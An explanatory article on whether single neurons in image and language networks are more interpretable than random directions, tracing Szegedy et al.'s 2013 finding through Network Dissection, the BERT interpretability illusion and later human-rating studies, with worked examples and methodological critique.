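# Random directions and single neurons: the 2013 finding of Szegedy et al. and its later tests

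## What did Szegedy and his co-authors test in 2013, and what did they find?

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns its list into a guess such as "dog" or "keyboard". Each number in a layer's list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Training determines what each unit responds to, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network has learned. An obvious way to start is to pick one unit and look at the pictures that produce its highest activations.

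Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that this kind of inspection gives results that look just as good when a random mixture of units replaces the single unit. They concluded that the meaning probably lies in the whole space of activations rather than in separate units. The paper is famous for its work on adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person hardly notices but the network misclassifies them. When the machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, the citation covered only the adversarial examples. The finding about mixtures of units takes up one short section and four figures.

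### Units, directions and the natural basis

Take a layer with just three units. For an image x it produces three activations, which together make up φ(x), for instance (5, 0, 1). These can serve as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. That space is the layer's activation space, and every image is a point in it. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units and so as many dimensions, but nothing else changes. (A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image. For such a layer, "unit" here means one whole channel, the output of one filter.)

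A direction is a vector in activation space. An image's score on a direction is the inner product of the vector with φ(x): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The vector e₁ = (1, 0, 0) gives back the activation of the first unit and ignores the other two, and e₂ and e₃ do the same for the second and third. These three vectors are the natural basis. Any vector that points elsewhere mixes units. Here are four invented images, with their scores on each unit and on the mixture v = (2, 1, −1):

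| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The top-activating examples are A for unit 1, B for unit 2 and D for unit 3. Image C scores highest on v, although it isn't the top image for any single unit. Doubling v would double every score without changing the ranking, so only the vector's direction matters. A random direction has entries chosen by chance, so it will almost never line up with a single unit and is in effect a weighted mixture of all of them.

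### Naming a unit after its top images

Szegedy and his co-authors questioned a widely used practice. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced the object detector R-CNN, describes picking a unit, treating it as an object detector in its own right, running it over about 10 million image regions held out from training, sorting the regions by activation and looking at the top of the list. The paper shows six of the 256 distinct units in one layer, with 16 regions for each. It calls one unit a red blob detector, and another fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots.

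Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did much the same with the nine strongest activations of each channel, and described channels that responded to dog faces, birds' legs and keyboards. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but a second visualisation technique highlighted the grass in the background. Fergus was also one of Szegedy's six co-authors on the 2013 paper on random directions.

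Some of this earlier work included numerical controls. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a neuron that told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, the best neuron of the same network before training scored 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74.0%. The paper also shows the neuron's top 48 images, with a warning that such a display can suffer from fitting to noise. Its summary of baselines does not include the comparison Szegedy and his co-authors made, which was with a random mixture of the trained neurons.

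### The experiment

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a set I of images that come from the same source as the training data but that the network did not train on.
2. For unit i, find the images x in I that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, or come close to the maximum.
3. Draw a random vector v with as many entries as the layer has units, and find the images in I that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩.
4. Set out each group of images in a row and judge by eye whether the images in a row have something in common.

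Szegedy and colleagues did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test set as I. They then repeated it with AlexNet, at the time the best-known network for classifying photographs, using the validation set of the photograph collection ImageNet. For each network the figures show four units and four random directions, and each has a caption in which the authors put into words what the images share:

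| Network | Captions for single units | Captions for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | lower round stroke; upper round stroke or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

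Without the column headings, a reader would have trouble telling which captions describe single units and which describe random directions. "White dogs", a caption for a random direction, is if anything more specific than "postures", a caption for a single unit. Both columns also include captions that need an "or" to cover their images, so some of the themes were loose in each.

### What follows from the comparison

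The random directions served as a control. Researchers had taken a coherent row of images as evidence that training had made a particular unit stand for something. If the units form what Szegedy and colleagues call a distinguished basis, then random directions, which training had no reason to single out, should produce noticeably less coherent rows. Judging by eye, Szegedy and colleagues found that they did not. A coherent row therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish a unit from an arbitrary mixture of units.

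Szegedy et al. concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one "for inspecting the properties of φ(x)". This is a modest conclusion about a method, and it is hard to dispute if the rows of images were typical. Anyone who wants to argue that units are special needs other evidence.

They also drew a much stronger conclusion about networks, that the space carries the bulk of the semantic information and the individual units do not. They hedged this with "suggests" and "it seems", and said that the result "puts into question" the idea that networks disentangle the factors of variation in their data, one per coordinate. The experiment gives this conclusion less support. A direction for white dogs that runs across all the units indicates that meaningful directions need not coincide with units, but it doesn't show whether units are meaningful more often, or more cleanly, than random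 directions. The experiment looked only at the very top of each ranking, so a unit might track one concept through its whole range of activation while a random direction shows a theme among its few highest scorers and nothing recognisable below them. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the analysis covers a particular subset of inputs and does not explain how the network behaves on the rest.

### The comparison with word vectors

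To support the stronger conclusion, Szegedy and his co-authors cited work on word embeddings, which give each word a vector and place words with similar uses near each other. They credited Mikolov and co-workers with a similar and "even stronger" result, that directions in this space encode relations and analogies between words. They added that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything.

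The mathematics behind this is short. As *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) explains, the usual models learn one vector for each word and another for each context, and they depend only on the inner products between the two. Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors in the rows of C, and all those inner products are the entries of WCᵀ. Now rotate both sets by the same matrix Q. Since QQᵀ is the identity,

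(WQ)(CQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀCᵀ = WCᵀ.

Rotating a word embedding can change every coordinate of every word without changing the model's predictions. For this reason, *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats two embeddings that differ by a rotation as essentially identical. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) explains that rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the angles researchers usually use to compare words, but other linear transformations can change these comparisons.

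This argument only partly carries over to image networks. It proves that the coordinates of word vectors are arbitrary, because nothing in the model treats one coordinate differently from a mixture of coordinates. Networks like AlexNet do treat them differently, because they apply the function max(x, 0) to each unit separately, which sets negative values to zero. Rotating the list of unit values before this step gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The claim that AlexNet's coordinates are arbitrary therefore has to rest on the pictures.

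Even for word embeddings, the argument shows only that the coordinates training produces are arbitrary. Some sets of coordinates may still be more readable than others, and *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* proposes looking for rotations that make the components easier to interpret.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper gives limited detail about this test. The abstract mentions "various methods of unit analysis", but the section on units presents only the one described above. That section does not name the layer used to select the images, though the introduction refers to the last feature layer. The convolutional MNIST network is missing from the paper's list of architectures.

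More seriously, the authors do not say how many random directions they tried, what distribution they drew them from, or how they picked the eight in the figures. They state that the examples in one figure of adversarial images are strictly random, with no selection afterwards, but they do not say this about the figures for units and directions. Yet they claim that "any random direction" gives similarly interpretable results. Even if the eight directions were drawn at random without selection and all eight rows were coherent, close to a third of all random directions across the two networks could still be incoherent, because eight successes out of eight would then occur about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). If the authors chose the eight from a larger batch, the figures are even weaker evidence for the claim.

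Szegedy and his co-authors also gave the rows no score. They judged the rows themselves, and they describe no independent raters and no attempt to hide which rows came from units. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used paid workers, who looked at the 60 images that most activated a unit, named the theme and marked the images that did not fit it. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted. A similar score would have allowed a finer comparison between units and random directions than "both look meaningful". Measuring can also lead to a different conclusion. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) took the 2013 claim as its default hypothesis, measured how well units match known concepts, and found that a random rotation lowered the result.

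The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Szegedy and his co-authors did not show a row of images picked entirely at random, or say what caption they would have given it. The speaker at a Carnegie Mellon reading group raised this in November 2014, in slides later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The speaker argued that people are very good at finding links between random objects, and asked how much meaning they would read into a random collection of the same size. The objection applies as much to the old practice of naming units as to the critique of it. If viewers would find a theme in nearly any handful of photographs, then units and random directions would both pass the test regardless of what the network had learned, and we can infer very little about the network from their similar results.

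The slides cite an experiment that gives some idea of the danger. In *Human Rademacher Complexity*, Zhu, Rogers and Gibson gave students sheets of words or computer-generated shapes, each labelled A or B, and asked them to learn the two categories. The students did not know that the labels were random. With five items on the sheet, nine out of ten students came up with a rule anyway; one decided that the word categories depended on the letter T. With 40 items, about half said they believed the labels were random. Separating two groups is a different task from spotting what one group has in common, so the figures don't transfer directly to rows of photographs. But they suggest that the number of images in a row matters a good deal, and that nine, as in the display by Zeiler and Fergus, is not many. At every sheet size above five, the students fitted random labels to words better than to shapes,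 and Zhu and colleagues linked this to how much people already know about words. Photographs of dogs and flowers are probably closer to words in that respect.

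## Are single neurons more interpretable than random directions when interpretability is measured?

In 2013, Szegedy et al. judged units and random directions by eye and found them equally interpretable. When researchers later measured interpretability, they found that units were more interpretable. In the best-known test, replacing a layer's units with random directions cut the number of recognisable concepts by 80%. However, directions that an algorithm picks out from the data have since proved more interpretable than units in several comparisons.

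### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) got the 80% figure in *Network Dissection* by using a definition of "interpretable" that a computer could check. They treated each unit as a detector that marks regions of an image, and measured how well those regions matched labeled ones.

1. Take a large set of labelled images. Theirs, called Broden, merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from objects and their parts to textures and colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several: one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
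2. Run every image through the network and record the activation of unit k at each position. Find the threshold Tₖ that these activations exceed only 0.5% of the time.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area where it reaches Tₖ. This area is the unit's mask, Mₖ(x).
4. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels that carry the label for concept c. The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images x that have labels of the relevant kind:

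IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

5. Count unit k as a detector for c if the score is above 0.04. If the unit passes for several concepts, keep only the best match.
6. Count the different concepts that the layer's units detect. This is the number of unique detectors, so ten units that all detect dogs add one to the total.

If a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500, and 500 pixels fall in both, the union is 2,000 pixels and the score is 0.25. A cut-off of 0.04 requires much less overlap, so two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a mask scattered at random over 0.5% of the pixels would score at most about 0.005 on any concept.

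Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. They showed paid raters 15 image patches for each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. These percentages leave out units for which people had found no valid description. The score is therefore a better guide to what people see in conv5, where the group tested random directions, than in the early layers.

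### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for why single units are interpretable. The first is that most directions in activation space correspond to interpretable concepts, so a unit is interpretable only because nearly any direction would be. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training converges on a special basis in which units line up with concepts. They took the first as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations".

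If most directions are interpretable, the directions in a random basis should match about as many concepts as the units do, though perhaps not the same ones, whereas if the units form a special basis, the random directions should match fewer.

The layer conv5 has 256 units, with activations f(x). Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation, a 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix Q, and replaced f(x) with Qf(x). Each of the 256 new values is the projection of f(x) onto one random direction, and these directions are at right angles to one another, as the units' directions are. They then scored the new coordinates in the same way as the units and found 80% fewer unique detectors.

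They also tried smaller rotations, using fractional powers Q^α, where α ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If Q turned a plane by 60 degrees, for example, Q^½ would turn it by 30. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

The rotation takes nothing away from what the network can do. Let g stand for all the layers after conv5, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)). Define a new upper part g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which turns its input back before using it. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

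g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The rotated network gives the same answer for every image, but far fewer of its units match a concept, so good performance doesn't guarantee interpretable units. The 2013 paper conflated the information in a layer with how easily a person can read it from individual units. Any rotation preserves the information, which belongs to the whole space, but it can make the units harder to interpret.

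The longer follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested the rotation without relying on g′, which might seem artificial because it contains the exact rotation needed to undo the change. It froze the lower layers of an AlexNet for scenes and retrained the upper layers from scratch, once with the rotation in place and once without it. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. The paper also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on the objects in ImageNet. Interpretability dropped in both, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more interpretable units to lose.

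How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of unique detectors while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5%, against 50.0% without it). They guess that rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Architecture may matter too. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a tool for measuring how activations are spread around a network's axes. It reports several examples in which activations tend to line up with the privileged basis, which is the one the architecture treats differently from others and is not always the basis of single units.

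### Why the rows could still look coherent in 2013

The 80% drop is compatible with eight coherent rows out of eight because the two tests measured different things. For five concepts, the follow-up paper shows the best-matching unit next to the best-matching direction from a random rotation. For most concepts, the unit is clearly better in both its score and its top images. For heads, though, the random direction's top images also look highly consistent, and its weakness appears only in the score over the whole dataset, so someone who saw just the images would have called it a head detector.

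The criteria for success also differed. Szegedy and colleagues could describe a row of images in any words, including two descriptions joined by "or", while Network Dissection counts only a match with one concept from a fixed list. A direction whose top images are all white dogs would score on "dog", but its score would fall for every dog of another colour it missed. The two studies may also have tested different layers.

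The 80% figure can also exaggerate the loss, because it comes from counting the concepts above a cut-off. A direction whose score falls from 0.05 to 0.035 counts as a complete loss. A fifth of the detectors remained, so some random directions do match a concept by this standard.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reached a conclusion between the two results. They studied GoogLeNet, another image classifier, using both the dataset images that most excited a unit or direction and synthetic images optimised to excite it. In their experience random directions often seem interpretable, "but at a lower rate than basis directions". They gave no figures for these rates, and they hand-picked the random directions in their illustration for being interpretable, so this is an informed impression rather than a third measurement. It fits both earlier results well, because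 if a fair share of random directions look meaningful, a small sample judged by eye could easily miss the difference.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Network Dissection gives a unit or direction no credit for a concept that Broden lacks. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the method works only as well as its dataset and that later versions of Broden would cover more concepts. According to the follow-up paper, the method can miss concepts such as the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a detector for it would score poorly on "chair". The method also can't recognise a group of units that represent one concept together.

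Gaps in Broden's list of concepts could explain the drop only if the list misses the concepts found by random directions more often than those found by units. This is possible, because every Broden concept corresponds to an English word, and a mixture of 256 units might well pick out something coherent that no word describes. The safest reading of the rotation test is that units match ordinary, nameable concepts much more often than random directions do. The test doesn't measure whether people would also find units more coherent without a list.

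Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold also restricts the result to the upper end of each unit's range, though it covers much more of the ranking than a row of top images does. In the follow-up paper, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses when only the strongest activations count, but with a looser threshold the best match for both is the colour brown. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, published in 2024, argues more generally that describing a neuron's highest activations is not enough to explain it.

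### Units against directions chosen on purpose

Random directions are a weak baseline. If single neurons are more interpretable than random directions, they are special to some degree, but another basis might be more interpretable still, and several groups have looked for one.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) measured interpretability without a list of concepts. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between a direction's top five images, as estimated by a second network trained to predict how alike two images look. This kind of similarity predicted human choices from an earlier experiment moderately well for early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and less well for later ones, so Klindt and colleagues limited the main analysis to a 256-unit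 early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier.

The highest-scoring directions were the centres of clusters found by K-means, an algorithm that groups similar activations. They scored higher than the units, and also higher than directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, three standard ways of breaking data into components. But Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so some of the advantage may come from grouping similar images together rather than from anything the network has learned.

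They also added units together in pairs, the simplest kind of mixture. Most sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair, though a good fraction scored higher. This adds only weak evidence that mixing reduces interpretability, because a sum exactly as interpretable as a third unit picked at random would still score lower than the better of the two about two times in three.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested human judgements on a larger scale in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, revised in 2026. They recruited 481 people online. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit or direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested 80 units in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each unit with a direction. To find each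 direction, they took the 300 images that most excited the unit, used non-negative matrix factorisation to extract ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, a participant could answer correctly without noticing what the unit responds to, for example if the nine strong images all showed monkeys and the contrasting ones did not. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from similar categories.

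| Experiment | Correct answers for units | Correct answers for chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The chosen directions scored higher than the units each time, and their scores rose in deeper layers, while the units' scores showed no significant trend. The units still did much better than chance, so the result does not support the idea that single units are meaningless. Colin and colleagues admit that matching the categories only partly solved the problem. They also extracted each direction from the top images of one unit, and they leave open how well directions learned from a layer's full range of activations would do.

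Principal components are more directly comparable to the rotation test because they form a rotated basis, like the one that Q produces, except that the data determine the rotation. The first component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared this basis with the units of AlexNet. They ordered images along each component or unit, made a shuffled copy, and asked 22 people which version showed a coherent transition. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with units.

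Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variation in one layer of AlexNet, while it takes 2,782 units to account for the same share. Principal components were certain to do better on this measure, because they are by definition the directions that capture the most variation, but such a large gap means that the units share much of their variation. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the most variable units did.

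A random rotation of AlexNet made its coordinates harder to interpret, and a carefully chosen rotation made them easier. These results use different measures, but they are compatible because the basis of single neurons can be more interpretable than nearly all others without being the most interpretable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small worked example of how much the choice of basis can matter. When the network is tested one neuron at a time, it appears not to represent its two inputs separately. After a change of basis, the first coordinate equals the first input and the second equals the second input.

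### Language models

All the measurements above come from image networks, most of which date from the 2010s. The evidence considered here for language models is thinner. Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison by Bricken and co-workers between a language model's neurons and directions from a learned dictionary. One member of Bricken's team rated 162 neurons and dictionary directions, using examples from across the range of activation and not just the top, and found the dictionary directions substantially more interpretable. A single rater from the research team is less reliable than several hundred strangers, but sampling the whole range avoids the main weakness of the 2013 test.

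That comparison, as Colin and colleagues describe it, did not include random directions, and neither did their own. Each study also measured something different, so researchers can't combine these results with the rotation test to place random directions, units and chosen directions on one scale. David Bau, who co-led the work on Network Dissection, writes in course notes from 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, that some individual neurons do seem to encode specific concepts, but that many others don't clearly match any concept people can understand.

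## Why do the top examples of a random direction look alike?

A trained network tends to place similar inputs close together in activation space. The inputs furthest along a direction are therefore often neighbours that look alike, whether or not the direction represents anything. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the effect but seems to explain less of it.

### How clusters produce coherent rows

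As an illustration, take an invented layer of three units. Its cat images all lie near the point (3, 1, 0), its car images near (0, 3, 1) and its images of printed text near (1, 0, 3). These are the clusters' scores on three directions that each mix all the units:

| Direction | Cats | Cars | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −2)/3 | 2.33 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| (1, −2, 2)/3 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.33 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

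The top images for the first direction are all cats, so a viewer would probably call it a cat detector. The second would look like a text detector. A direction gives a mixed row only when clusters nearly tie for the highest values along it, as they do for the third, and this is rare if the clusters are tight. The first two directions look selective because some cluster must have the highest values along any direction, and nothing about the layer distinguishes these two from the others.

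The labels also depend on which images are in the dataset. Without the cats, the first direction's top images would be cars, even though the network would be the same. A real layer also has far more than three clusters, so images from unrelated clusters may score almost as high on a direction as those from the top cluster. This would explain how a random direction can have top images that look alike and still do poorly in Network Dissection, which covers the whole dataset.

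Clustering could also explain some of the 2013 captions. Two of the four random directions in AlexNet seemed to respond to dogs, and more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. With so many dog images, dogs could plausibly be the top examples for many directions.

### The 2013 test repeated on a language model

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the closest repetition of the 2013 test with proper controls. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The researchers represented each sentence by the 768 activations that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of the input. They picked neurons and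 directions at random and found the ten sentences that scored highest on each.

They also assembled sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, a baseline that Szegedy and colleagues did not include. Two annotators looked at each set and noted any property that the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. The paper doesn't say whether they knew which top-scoring sets came from neurons and which from random directions.

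| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns annotators found were about as strong for random directions as for neurons. They covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

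The low figure for random sentences greatly weakens the objection that viewers would find a theme in any handful of examples. They sometimes did, but far too rarely to produce rates of 80%. The top sentences do resemble one another, but this doesn't distinguish neurons from random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, likewise treats coherent top examples, taken alone, as weak evidence for any particular account of how a network represents things.

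The samples are too small to show that annotators find patterns equally often in neurons and random directions. These counts are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way. The rates also varied by collection. For novels, both annotators found a pattern in three of six neurons and two of six random directions. BERT's final layer is also less likely to have special neurons than a layer of AlexNet, because BERT doesn't apply a function like max(x, 0) to each of these coordinates. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the 80% drop that Bau and colleagues measured when they rotated an image network.

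### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Neuron 221 in BERT's final layer seems easy to interpret from the Quora questions alone. Its top sentences there are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the Wikipedia passages, however, its top sentences begin with a date and report events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences describe characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

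A reader could confidently describe the neuron from any one of these lists, but each list would lead to a different description. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report that many other neurons behave the same way. After grouping patterns with the same meaning, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The paper does not make clear how many neurons this average covers, since its counts for the separate collections add up to only 25.

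The Quora list on its own would have passed the 2013 test. Szegedy and colleagues used one set of images for each network, so their experiment could not have detected a change like this between datasets.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, to the geometry of BERT's activation space and to the annotators.

Each of the four collections covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the space. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's activations which collection it came from. So the sentences that score highest on a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Top sentences from different collections can still activate a neuron about equally strongly. When the researchers compared pairs of collections across all neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38%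 of cases.

This explains why the patterns change, but not why there are patterns in the first place. For that, the researchers distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- If it is a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in a certain direction, from any starting point.
- If it is a dataset-level concept, this works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
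- If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics cluster together, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that annotators were mostly noticing local clusters. If so, a direction's top sentences should be about as close to one another as each of them is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. To test this, they measured closeness by the inner product. They made one histogram, h₁, of the closeness between top sentences and their ten nearest neighbours, and another, h₂, of the closeness among the top sentences themselves. The locality score is the overlap between the two, summed over the bins i:

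L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with nothing in common score 0. For example, bins of (2, 5, 3) and (4, 4, 2) score 8/12, or 0.67.

Neurons that the annotators found meaningful had an average locality score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for meaningless ones (p = 0.0004). Meaningful neurons scored higher in all four collections, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, Quora and the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. That is a strong claim to base on two scores so close to zero. They also acknowledge that a global concept can score high if its sentences lie close together, although a global concept can't explain a pattern that disappears when the dataset changes.

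Outliers also contribute, because a sentence that lies far from all the others ranks near the top on many directions at once. In the Quora collection, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. The annotators therefore saw some sentences repeatedly, which makes the 58 neurons and directions less independent than they seem. Outliers do not fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

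Finally, the annotators probably imagined some of the patterns. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, and they disagreed on 38% of the random sets.

### Some directions do carry a stable meaning

Directions in BERT may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts by sorting each collection's sentences into five groups, from the lowest to the highest activation of a neuron, and counting how often a word appeared in each group. If the counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily through all five groups only 1.7% of the time (2/5!). Within a single collection, they did so for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs.

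In all four collections at once, the figure was 1.9%. If the collections were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.5%, the product of their separate rates. Most of the pairs that passed also changed in the same direction in all four. The words were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "she", along with quotation marks. The researchers report these counts only for neurons, so we can't tell from them whether neurons do better than random directions in this respect.

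A list of top sentences is a poor way to find such global directions. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share something other than the concept the direction tracks. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might each illustrate a different one and have nothing in common. Random directions are mixtures of this sort, yet annotators found patterns in 82% of them, which is another reason to think that much of the resemblance comes from clusters.

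### What the maximum of a function leaves open

There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on top examples. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied synthetic images optimised to excite a unit, like those that Olah and colleagues used. Treat the unit as a function f that assigns every possible image a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an observer knows which images have the highest and lowest values, and what those values are. How well can the observer predict f for a new image?

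Always guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum of f gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the observer knows that f is part of a trained neural network, because for any method there is another function with the same maximum and minimum for which the error is at least half the range. The observer also cannot reliably tell whether a new image's value is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

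For example, two units might both output 1 for a certain white dog and 0 for a grey square, but one outputs 0.9 for every other dog and the other outputs 0.1. An observer who sees only the white dog and the square cannot tell the units apart.

This worst-case result shows that misleading functions exist, but not that they are common in real networks. It also concerns the optimum over all possible images, whereas the 2013 test used the highest scorers in a dataset. The same reasoning applies to a dataset, though. The top nine images fix nine values and set an upper limit on the rest, but the other images could come in any order below that limit.

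Geirhos and colleagues also found that an attractive optimised image need not correspond to anything the network does. In ResNet-50, 156 channels did not activate for any image in the ImageNet training set. The researchers optimised images for five of these silent channels and five ordinary ones, and saw no obvious difference between the two groups. In a poster on the work, they recommend using such images to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them. That seems the right use for rows of top images too.

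### How to run a random-direction control

A good control first needs enough random directions, drawn from a stated distribution, with results reported for all of them. With eight random directions in 2013 and 33 in the BERT study, researchers could detect only large differences. They would need about 290 neurons and 290 random directions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%.

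Such tests should also include sets of random inputs, because it is hard to guess how often people succeed without useful information. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with the kind of two-image choice that they had used in 2024. They replaced the example images that excite a unit with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which should have reduced people to guessing. People were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a second network, rather than 50%, probably because they could rule out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 had scored as the more interpretable of the two, by 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when the scores are measured from these baselines. The same concern applies to their 2024 comparison of units and chosen directions, which assumed that guessing would give 50%.

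Raters should not know whether a set comes from a unit, a random direction or a random draw. The BERT annotators differed enough that expectations could affect the result, so each set also needs more than one rater. Raters make mistakes even on simple judgements. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether images contained clear concepts such as a lizard, and about 13% of the answers were wrong.

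Neuron 221 is the best argument for using several datasets. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied directions that an algorithm had learned from two language models. One language model described each direction, and another scored how well the description predicted the direction's activations. On one of their four scores, the ten best directions in one general collection of web text overlapped less than expected by chance with the ten best in another. On three of the scores, drawing new examples from the same collection reduced the overlap to around chance or below. Averages over many directions were much more stable, so a control can support a comparison of two groups even when it can't reliably rank their members.

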